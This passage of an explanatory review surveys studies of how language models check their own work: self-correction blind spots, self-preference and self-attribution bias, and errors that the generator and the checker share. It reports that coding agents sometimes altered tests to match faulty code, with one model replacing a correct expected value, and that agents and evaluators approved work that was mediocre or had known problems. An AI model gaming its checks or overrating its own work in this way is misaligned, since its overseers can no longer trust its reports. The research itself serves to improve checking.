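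The size of this effect determines how much a user can gain from the simple step of pasting the answer into a new chat. Doing so should expose errors that the model accepts because they appear in its own turn, but it will not help if the model lacks the knowledge to do better.

### Self-preference

Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output over alternatives, is a related but different effect. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines it as rating one's own text above texts that human annotators consider equally good. Self-preference involves comparing different texts, so a model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better.

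Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations by using problems with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model wrote each one. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own answers was mostly justified. When it chose its own answer and only one of the two was right, its own was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

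Even the 86% may overstate bias, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeating the comparison. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better answer, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 19-point difference suggests self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

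### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error in two positions to avoid comparing different texts. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. In the "internal" version, the wrong answer appears in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. In the "external" version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrects the external error but not the internal one.

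Let P_internal and P_external be the shares of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer in each version. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − P_internal / P_external.

On trivial questions like 1 + 1, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of external errors but only 42.7% of internal ones. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427 / 0.997, or 57.2%. A blind spot of zero means the position of the error makes no difference.

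Because the measure is a ratio, a larger blind spot does not always mean a larger drop in accuracy. On the hardest problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered from 38.2% of external errors and 8.0% of internal ones. Its blind spot is therefore 79%, but its 30-point gap is much smaller than Sonnet's 57-point gap.

The benchmark has three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with real errors made by language models. Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and their blind spot averaged 64.5%. The average blind spot over the three sets was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

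The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer, on average. For the middle column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn.

| | Error in the model's turn | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

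The models behind these averages differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B recovered from 0.4%.

The internal version, unlike self-examination, does not ask the model to check anything, so the benchmark measures whether the model corrects itself unprompted. The model can end its turn without doing so, which counts as a failure. In the external version, it has to respond to a message that contains a mistake. Tsui notes that the design changes the role and the position of the turn together, so it cannot show which of them matters.

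### "Wait" and the training data

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Because every solution in the benchmark is wrong, the experiment cannot show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, which is the usual risk of a prompt that hints at a mistake.

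Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in post-training. Human demonstrations tend to be polished, so a model rarely sees a reply in which the writer makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "Hold on". In five common collections of instructions and replies, the median example contained none. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

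To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. On the grade-school problems, its recovery from internal errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its recovery from external errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also made the blind spot smaller but accounted for only a small part of the change. Models already trained to reason at length had small blind spots, and some recovered from internal errors slightly more often than from external ones.

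Tsui also changed the model's activations directly, without changing the prompt. The difference between a model's average activations in the two versions is a direction that represents whose turn the error is in. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards the "user" side raised its recovery rate from internal errors on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the role affects whether it corrects an error. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

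### Asking for an audit

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect persists when the prompt does ask for a check. They inserted a wrong claim into a model's written reasoning, then told the model to check that reasoning and explicitly correct any wrong intermediate result. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other versions, they added a second copy as a user message, as tool output, or in a block labelled as memory.

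The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten of them, at least one of the outside labels significantly increased how often the model identified the claim as wrong. The best label added 23 to 93 percentage points in those ten. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the rate rose from 16.7% to 70.0% when the copy was in the memory block.

Drawing attention to the claim explains little of this increase. In a control experiment, placing a second copy of the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Warning Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

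However, the outside labels hardly changed how often the final answer was right. The models often redid the calculation and reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. That omission is still a failure in self-examination, where the user needs the verdict. The increases are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only problems where the model had not corrected the claim before the audit.

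### Errors that the models made themselves

Inserted errors let researchers compare the same mistake in two positions. But they can exaggerate the effect of changing position, because an inserted error may be in a problem the model can easily solve, while a natural error is in one it has already failed to solve.

Tsui tested this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using wrong answers the models had produced themselves. When a user's message presented these answers, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. When the message instead presented errors inserted in grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 65% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 90%.

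Some of the natural errors came from extremely hard problems, but difficulty explains only part of the low correction rate. In one collection, the models corrected 6% to 10% of their errors, and this rose to 10.5% to 12.5% without the two sources of olympiad-level problems.

These figures suggest that changing an answer's apparent author can fix only a small share of a model's errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. If presenting the answers as someone else's work leads the model to correct 4.3% to 10.8% of its errors, it will fix between 9 and 22. Its accuracy will rise from 80% to between 80.9% and 82.2%, provided it does not change any right answers to wrong ones. If it corrected errors at the rate Llama corrects inserted ones, it would fix 130.

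The 64.5% blind spot is compatible with this small gain because it covers only errors that a model is able to correct, and the models may not have been able to correct most of the natural errors in these tests. Tsui calls the 4.3% to 10.8% a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to correct, since a model can fail to use knowledge it has. Some of the corrections may have had nothing to do with authorship, because a model that tries a problem again sometimes gets it right.

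The test was also harder than checking alone, because the models had to reach the right answer rather than just flag a wrong one. Larger models might do better at both.

### Rating code in three contexts

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged work that the models had actually produced. The paper defines self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate the same output more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it.

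In one experiment, models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers ran the software's tests to determine which patches worked, but the models did not see the results. They compared three ways of asking for the rating:

- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the patch is in the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
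- **Fresh context:** the user presents the patch in a new conversation.

The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. Ignoring ties, a failing patch therefore outranked a working one about 1%, 8% and 11% of the time, respectively. Since AUROC depends only on ranking, the drop means the models raised their ratings more for failing patches than for working ones.

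These AUROCs come from a single experiment and are not averages over the ten models. The paper is unclear about which model gave the ratings, since a figure caption names GPT-5 and the main text names Claude Sonnet 4. An AUROC of 0.99 is also very high for a check that does not run the code. In Song's test, a newer Claude model reviewing in fresh sessions missed over 70% of the planted errors. The differences between the three contexts are therefore better evidence than the near-perfect score in one of them.

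More reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning and found no consistent effect, though they measured this on ratings of security risk, not correctness. The 2025 study of 11 judges found that long reasoning reduced unjustified self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control, it helped some models and made others worse.

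### Naming the author

To test whether the bias comes from simply knowing who wrote the text, Khullar and colleagues presented code in a fresh context and varied only whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself, another model, or nobody. This test also used ratings of security risk. For a given model, the average ratings were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. Placing the code in the model's own earlier turn had a much larger effect.

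The researchers suggest that producing a text acts as a commitment that influences the model's later judgment of it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a similar pattern with answers to questions. When models could see their first answer, they became more confident in it without receiving relevant new information, and were less willing to change it after contrary advice.

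Labels can have a larger effect when quality is a matter of taste. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a choice. The models then rated sets labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The researchers matched sets that each judge had scored similarly without labels.

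Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Who had actually chosen the set made no significant difference. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labelled as another model's. When the judges rated research proposals on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

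The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Both are small compared with the largest shifts that Khullar and colleagues found when they moved the text, but either could change a close decision. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with verifiable answers, so their result may not apply to checking facts or calculations.

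### Why fixed examples overrate a self-checker

Developers usually test a checker on a fixed set of examples, often written by people or other models. If they plan to have the model check its own work within the same conversation, they imitate this by placing each example in the model's turn, as if the model had written it.

In the code experiment, this kind of test missed the bias because the examples were not the model's own. It gave an AUROC of 0.99 for both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, so the developer would conclude that having the model check in the same conversation does not make its ratings less accurate. When the model rated patches it had written, the AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.92.

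These two sets of figures are not conclusive by themselves, since the rater may have differed between them. Khullar and colleagues therefore had each of the ten models rate patches written by the others. Ratings rose most when a model rated its own patches in its own turn, and usually much less when it rated another model's patches in that position. This suggests that the models respond to something in their own output, as well as to where it appears. Similarly, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that judges favour their own outputs more strongly when they identify those outputs as their own.

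The choice of threshold can make the problem worse. A developer might accept patches rated 7 or higher because few failing patches in the fixed collection reach that score. If the model rates its own failing patches two points higher, those that would have scored 5 or 6 also pass, and the false acceptance rate in use will be higher than the one measured in the test.

In a more realistic test, the model generates the answers and then checks them in the format it will use in practice. Checking in a fresh context avoids most of the bias, but a model can still miss errors that both it and the generator tend to make, even when nothing shows who wrote the answer.

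### Splitting the generator from the evaluator

Developers have seen the same leniency in practice. In an engineering report from March 2026, Anthropic describes agents that confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre to a human. The problem was worst in subjective tasks such as designing web pages, where no test can show whether a layout is good. The report describes one engineer's experience of building software with Claude and includes no controlled comparison or measured error rates.

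The engineer's solution was to have one agent do the work and another evaluate it. The evaluator was still lenient towards text and designs made by language models, but it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. The generator could then use the evaluator's criticism to improve the next version.

Early evaluators found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed the prompt to address them. For the design tasks, the prompt also included examples with detailed scores, so the evaluation was not zero-shot.

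In one comparison, a single agent built a game-making program in which the game did not respond to the player's input. A system with a planner, a generator and an evaluator built one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. It is unclear how much the evaluator contributed, because the planner also expanded a short request into a detailed specification. The evaluator also had outside evidence, because it could click through the running program.

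The evaluator was worth its cost when the task was difficult for the generator. With Claude Opus 4.5, it found significant problems throughout the programs. The newer Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work reliably by itself, so the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on those parts. It remained useful on parts still at the limit of what the model could do.

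## Errors that the generator and the checker share

A fresh context removes the earlier conversation and any sign of who wrote the answer, but the checker still has the generator's weights. If those weights encode a falsehood, such as that an octahedron has eight corners, a new conversation gives the model no reason to doubt it. Similarly, a model that misreads evidence, for example by mistaking a shadow on an X-ray for fluid, will probably make the same mistake when it looks again.

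Error correlation is the extent to which two judges err on the same items more often than they would by chance. The higher it is, the weaker one judge is as a check on the other. Two judges who each make few errors can still be a poor safeguard if they make the same ones.

### How often two judges accept the same false claim

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) derive the rate at which two judges both accept a false claim. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first judge accepts it and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ the same way for the second judge. The averages of E₁ and E₂ over these claims are the judges' false acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂.

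The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both judges accept, so its average is the joint rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov(E₁, E₂) = P(both accept) − p₁p₂.

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Substituting and rearranging gives

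P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If each judge accepts 10% of false claims, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | False claims both judges accept | Share of one judge's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
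| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column is the closest to self-examination, where the generator has already made an error and the checker may or may not accept it. The match is not exact, because Gorbett and colleagues studied two models judging fixed claims from existing datasets, whereas in self-examination one model writes the claim and then judges it. They suggest that errors may be more strongly correlated when a model judges generated text, but they did not test this.

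Two judges can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, and 5% when the weaker judge also makes every error the better one makes. The rate at which they fail together differs tenfold between these cases, even though each judge's accuracy is the same.

### Testing a claim and its opposite

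Calculating ρ requires questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that can prove some shared errors without them. It uses complement pairs, which are two claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Each judge sees the two claims separately. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the test doesn't require knowing which. If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error.

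The test misses what Gorbett and colleagues call a flip, in which a judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. A flip is consistent, so without an answer key it looks the same as a correct verdict. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim. The test proves that the judges share an error in those 6 pairs but misses their shared errors in the other 4.

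Gorbett and colleagues ran the test on 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Using the models' unadjusted yes-or-no answers, the test exposed 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Much of that detection came from the models' tendency to answer yes to everything, which produces contradictions. With a stricter threshold that removed this tendency, the test exposed only 30% to 78%. A judge that always answered consistently would never fail the test, even if it accepted many false claims.

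A user can test a single model by asking it to verify an answer in one fresh context and the opposite answer in another. In a study of medical images, Jin and colleagues did something similar with 255 answers that the model Phi-4 had accepted, replacing each with a different answer to the same question. Phi-4 accepted both versions in 73% of cases. Some of those pairs may have been compatible, but it also accepted both versions in 63 of 68 cases where one was "yes" and the other "no".

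### Whose wrong answers a model accepts

VeriMap, a study by Jin and colleagues, is the most detailed measurement of shared errors in self-examination. The six vision-language models it tested, all small and open, accepted an average of 71.0% of their own wrong answers across five medical datasets, even in a fresh context. This rate alone does not show that the checker shares the generator's errors, because a lenient checker would accept many wrong answers from any source.

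To separate the two explanations, the researchers had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of a model judging its own error, allowing for differences in how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were to every checker.

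The odds ratios for this effect ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, where 1 means no difference. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If a model accepts 50% of comparable wrong answers from other models, a ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts 70% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means 90%.

This is to be expected when the generator and the checker share weights. The weights that made a wrong answer likely may also make it seem plausible when the model reads it. But Jin and colleagues point out that the ratios do not identify the cause. A model might also recognize the style of its own answers.

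A model that prefers its own style should accept more of its own answers, both right and wrong. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

| Checker | Odds ratio for own errors | Own wrong answers | Own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
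| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | +19 | +5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | +6 | +13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | +14 | +13 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | +18 | +8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | +36 | +10 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | +13 | +14 |

On average, the models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). This supports the idea that general self-preference is not the only cause. However, the difference varied widely between models. Gemma's preference was far stronger for its wrong answers, while MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, favoured its right answers just as much as its wrong ones. General self-preference might therefore explain most of the effect in MedGemma.

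### Looking at the same image again

Jin and colleagues tested whether seeing the proposed answer misleads the checker. They took questions that models had answered wrongly and had the same models answer them again in a fresh context, without the first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. In a stricter count that also rescored the new answers for correctness, 8.3% were right, 75.7% repeated the error, and 16.0% were wrong in another way or unclear.

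Solving the problem again is a poor check. When researchers accepted answers that matched the model's second attempt, about 90% of the wrong answers passed, more than when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

Another possible explanation is that the checker ignores the image and judges whether the answer sounds plausible. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset, usually one used for the same type of question. Of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, they still accepted 66.4%. Of the right answers, they still accepted 70.4%. So the image did affect some verdicts, but changing it removed right and wrong acceptances at almost the same rate. (The replacement may sometimes have shown the same finding, in which case the verdict should not have changed.)

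A smaller experiment tested what kind of information would help. Five models judged statements about whether a region's centre was to the left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it. With the image alone, they reached a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. This rose to 57% when they were also told the coordinate that settled the question, but was 44% when they were told the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. To help, the information had to distinguish the proposed answer from its alternative, and even then the models often failed to use it.

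### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues built a remedy, MirageCheck, around this requirement. It uses the same model throughout and rechecks only the answers that an ordinary check has accepted. It starts by having the model answer the question again without seeing the original answer, which produces a rival. Three more steps follow, each in a fresh context:

1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what the image would have to show to separate them. If one answer puts a lesion in the left lung and the other in the right, the question could be which side it is on.
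2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without being told which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

MirageCheck keeps the original answer only if the model picks it in the last step. It uses the rival answer to help decide what to look for, but does not count it against the original.

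The table compares MirageCheck with three simpler checks, with results averaged over the six models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers passed and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The share of right answers rejected is calculated from the other two columns.

| Check | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
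| Ask for a verdict | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| Answer again and compare | 89.9% | 5.6% | 52.2% |
| Describe the image before seeing the answer, then judge | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers than the others, but it rejected almost twice as many right answers as a plain request for a verdict did. Its balanced accuracy was the highest of the four, so it did more than reject answers at random, which would have pulled the figure towards 50%. Still, 59.8% is modest for a procedure that took about nine model calls per question. These averages come from the paper's per-model results. Its per-dataset results give a lower false acceptance rate for MirageCheck, 39.5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

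Extra calls alone do not explain the improvement. On two of the datasets, a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts passed 76.0% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck passed 55.8%, though fewer than half of the cases had usable verdicts from every method compared.

The researchers also removed one step at a time on part of a pathology dataset. False acceptance rose from 53% to 72% without Contrast, and to 69% without Measure or without Bind. Hiding information within the steps mattered less. Showing both answers to the model during Measure raised false acceptance by 3.0 points, and revealing the original answer during Bind raised it by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

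It is less clear how MirageCheck catches errors that the rival repeats. On one dataset, the researchers tried rejecting an accepted answer whenever a second attempt disagreed with it. This lowered false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%. Unless MirageCheck's rivals disagreed with the accepted answers much more often than the second attempts did, it must have rejected many wrong answers whose rivals had the same meaning. Contrast has nothing to separate in those cases, and the paper doesn't explain how Bind should choose.

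### When the verdict becomes feedback

A false acceptance does more harm when the model uses the verdict to revise its answer. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a checker judged the current answer and the generator answered again after seeing the verdict and explanation. Each method started from the same 6,000 answers, of which 41.2% were right.

With ordinary verdicts, accuracy fell to 38.6%. In 87.7% of the cases that began with a wrong answer, the checker accepted a wrong answer at least once. With MirageCheck, that share was 42.7%, and accuracy ended at 41.3%, very close to its starting value. MirageCheck prevented the drop in accuracy but did little to help the models find right answers. It also failed to reduce repeated false acceptance for MedGemma on three of the five datasets.

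VeriMap's figures probably overstate the problem for other kinds of tasks. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often for everyday images than for medical images. All six models in the main study were also far smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Models that grade their own proofs

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models on text in *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to problems from recent mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. Most of the problems required a proof. Mathematicians then labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions as right or wrong. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even if its own reasoning was sound.

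The same three models also graded the solutions. The table shows how well they judged the steps of all three generators.

| Checker | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps as right, regardless of their source. This problem was worse in the weaker checkers among the 23 general-purpose models in the full test. GPT-4.1 flagged only 14% of wrong steps.

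Gemini and GPT-5 both caught errors least often in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may simply have been harder to spot. VeriMap uses a statistical model to separate such differences between generators from the own-error effect. Pandit and colleagues made no such adjustment, so their results do not show how much of Gemini's difficulty came from judging itself. Gemini showed clearer signs of favoring its own proofs on correct steps, accepting 92.9% of them in its own proofs and 85.1% in GPT-5's.

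Pandit and colleagues also found that each model usually labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it wrote correctly. This is an easy standard to meet, because a checker that accepted every step would match the share written correctly without catching any errors.

### Tests that repeat the misunderstanding

Running code gives a model outside evidence, but the model usually decides what the result should be. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied this in programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. Six models, working as agents, could write, test and revise code before submitting it. The researchers examined all 249 completed submissions that failed an independent evaluation.

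In 71 of the 249 cases (28.5%), the agent's tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with its code. In one task, Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, had to calculate the stress in a metal bar that hardens as it deforms. It misinterpreted a material parameter, then calculated its tests' expected results using the same misinterpretation. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks.

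Other weaknesses were more common. In 73.1% of the failed submissions, the tests left out relevant cases, such as distorted shapes. In 70.3%, they checked only general properties that a wrong program can also have, such as matrix symmetry. A submission could have several of these problems. In another 12.0%, the agent explained away a discrepancy or changed the test to fit its code. On a related task, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that reproduced its program's wrong output.

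These percentages cover only failed submissions, so they are not the chance that a self-written test will share an error with the code. The labels are also uncertain. Three language models assigned them independently and agreed completely on 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

### Does a different model help?

A checker with different weights might not share the generator's false facts or its habits of reading an image. Using such a checker is no longer self-examination, but comparing its results with those of self-checking shows how much of the problem comes from using the same weights. Studies of how far different models' errors overlap appear to conflict because they counted different things.

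In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, using only questions that both models had answered wrongly. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

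Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some wrong options may also be likely choices for any model that can't find the right answer, so agreement above chance doesn't prove that two models were trained similarly.

When one model grades others, the errors they share can inflate the grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and marked the other models against it. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake, so this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same company or family.

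Tan and colleagues report a much lower overlap. They looked at self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time it is sampled. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

Much of the difference comes from what the two studies divide by. Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong. Model B answers 60 of them correctly, gives the same wrong answer as A on 24, and gives a different wrong answer on 16. Kim and colleagues divide by the number of questions both models got wrong, so the overlap is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Tan and colleagues divide by all the questions A got wrong, which gives 24 out of 100, or 24%. They also required B to repeat A's error in every sample. If B did so on only 10 of the 24 questions, the overlap would be 10%.

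The question format matters too, because Tan and colleagues asked open-ended questions, which allow more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions with four options. Their figure also comes from a single pair of models, the second much larger than the first, while Kim and colleagues averaged over thousands of pairs.

The larger denominator is more relevant to someone choosing a checker, because a second model that knows the right answer can expose the error. But neither study measured how often one model would accept another's wrong answer, and a checker can accept an answer that it would not have given itself.

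### Model families and the joint-error formula

Gorbett and colleagues measured acceptance directly, but they used the outputs of classifiers trained on each model's activations instead of the model's written verdicts. They compared pairs of models from the same family, such as two Llama models, with pairs from different families. The table shows the results for two kinds of classifier.

| | Same family | Different families |
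|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accepted, first classifier | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accepted, second classifier | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairs of judges from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but they accepted almost as many of the same false claims. Lowering the correlation has only a small effect in the joint-error formula. If two judges each accept 10% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. The chance overlap, p₁p₂, falls only if the judges become more accurate. In these experiments, it accounted for about half of the false claims that both judges accepted.

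Two of the five families contained only one model each, which was less accurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. Leaving those models out did not change the conclusion. Joint acceptance varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between the averages. A developer would therefore learn more from measuring a particular pair's errors on the intended task than from knowing which companies made the models.

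### Two reviews by one model or by two

The most direct comparison for a user is between a second review by the same model and one by a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 items, with their 150 planted errors, from the earlier test of fresh-session reviews by Claude Opus 4.6. The other reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

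Two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors between them, or 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7%. The 14-percentage-point difference is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0.

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, so this does not show that the difference between the models caused the gain. On the 29 items where both GPT-5.4 reviews had worked, those two reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a gap that could be due to chance. A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, was no better than Claude's review of its own work in the original conversation.

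Claude and GPT-5.4 found somewhat different errors. Song measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found, divided by the number that either found. Overlap was 52% for two fresh-session reviews by Claude and 59% for two by GPT-5.4, but 46% for one review by each model. It was only 37% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because Gemini found fewer errors.

The mixed pair's misses were still far from independent. In the reviews behind the 56.7% figure, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have been missed by both models. The actual number was 65, an error correlation of about 0.31 in the joint-error formula.

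The headline figures are also the most favourable in the study. In other combinations of the same reviews, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%, so mixed pairs still did better, but at a lower level. Claude's reviews also come from the earlier study, with the same problems of missing raw output and mixed languages.

### Separating ability from difference

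Hamdi and colleagues also had one model write code and another test it. The tester wrote tests from the task description and could run the program but not read its source. Only the tester could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 84.7% when the roles were reversed. The best result for a single agent was 78.8%.

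That single agent used a different model, Claude Opus 5. Astra and Fable scored 68.8% and 79.4% when each wrote a program in one reply without running it. Compared with that setup, the paired system added code execution, a separate tester and a second model at once. No experiment paired either model with a copy of itself, which would have shown how much the second model contributed.

Tan and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the checker's ability from the effect of its difference from the generator. They trained classifiers to detect Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, using its activations together with those of a second model that had read the same answer. With Qwen2.5-7B's activations alone, the AUROC was 0.825.

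| Second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (same family, smaller) | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (different family, smaller) | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (same family, larger) | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (different family, larger) | 0.879 |

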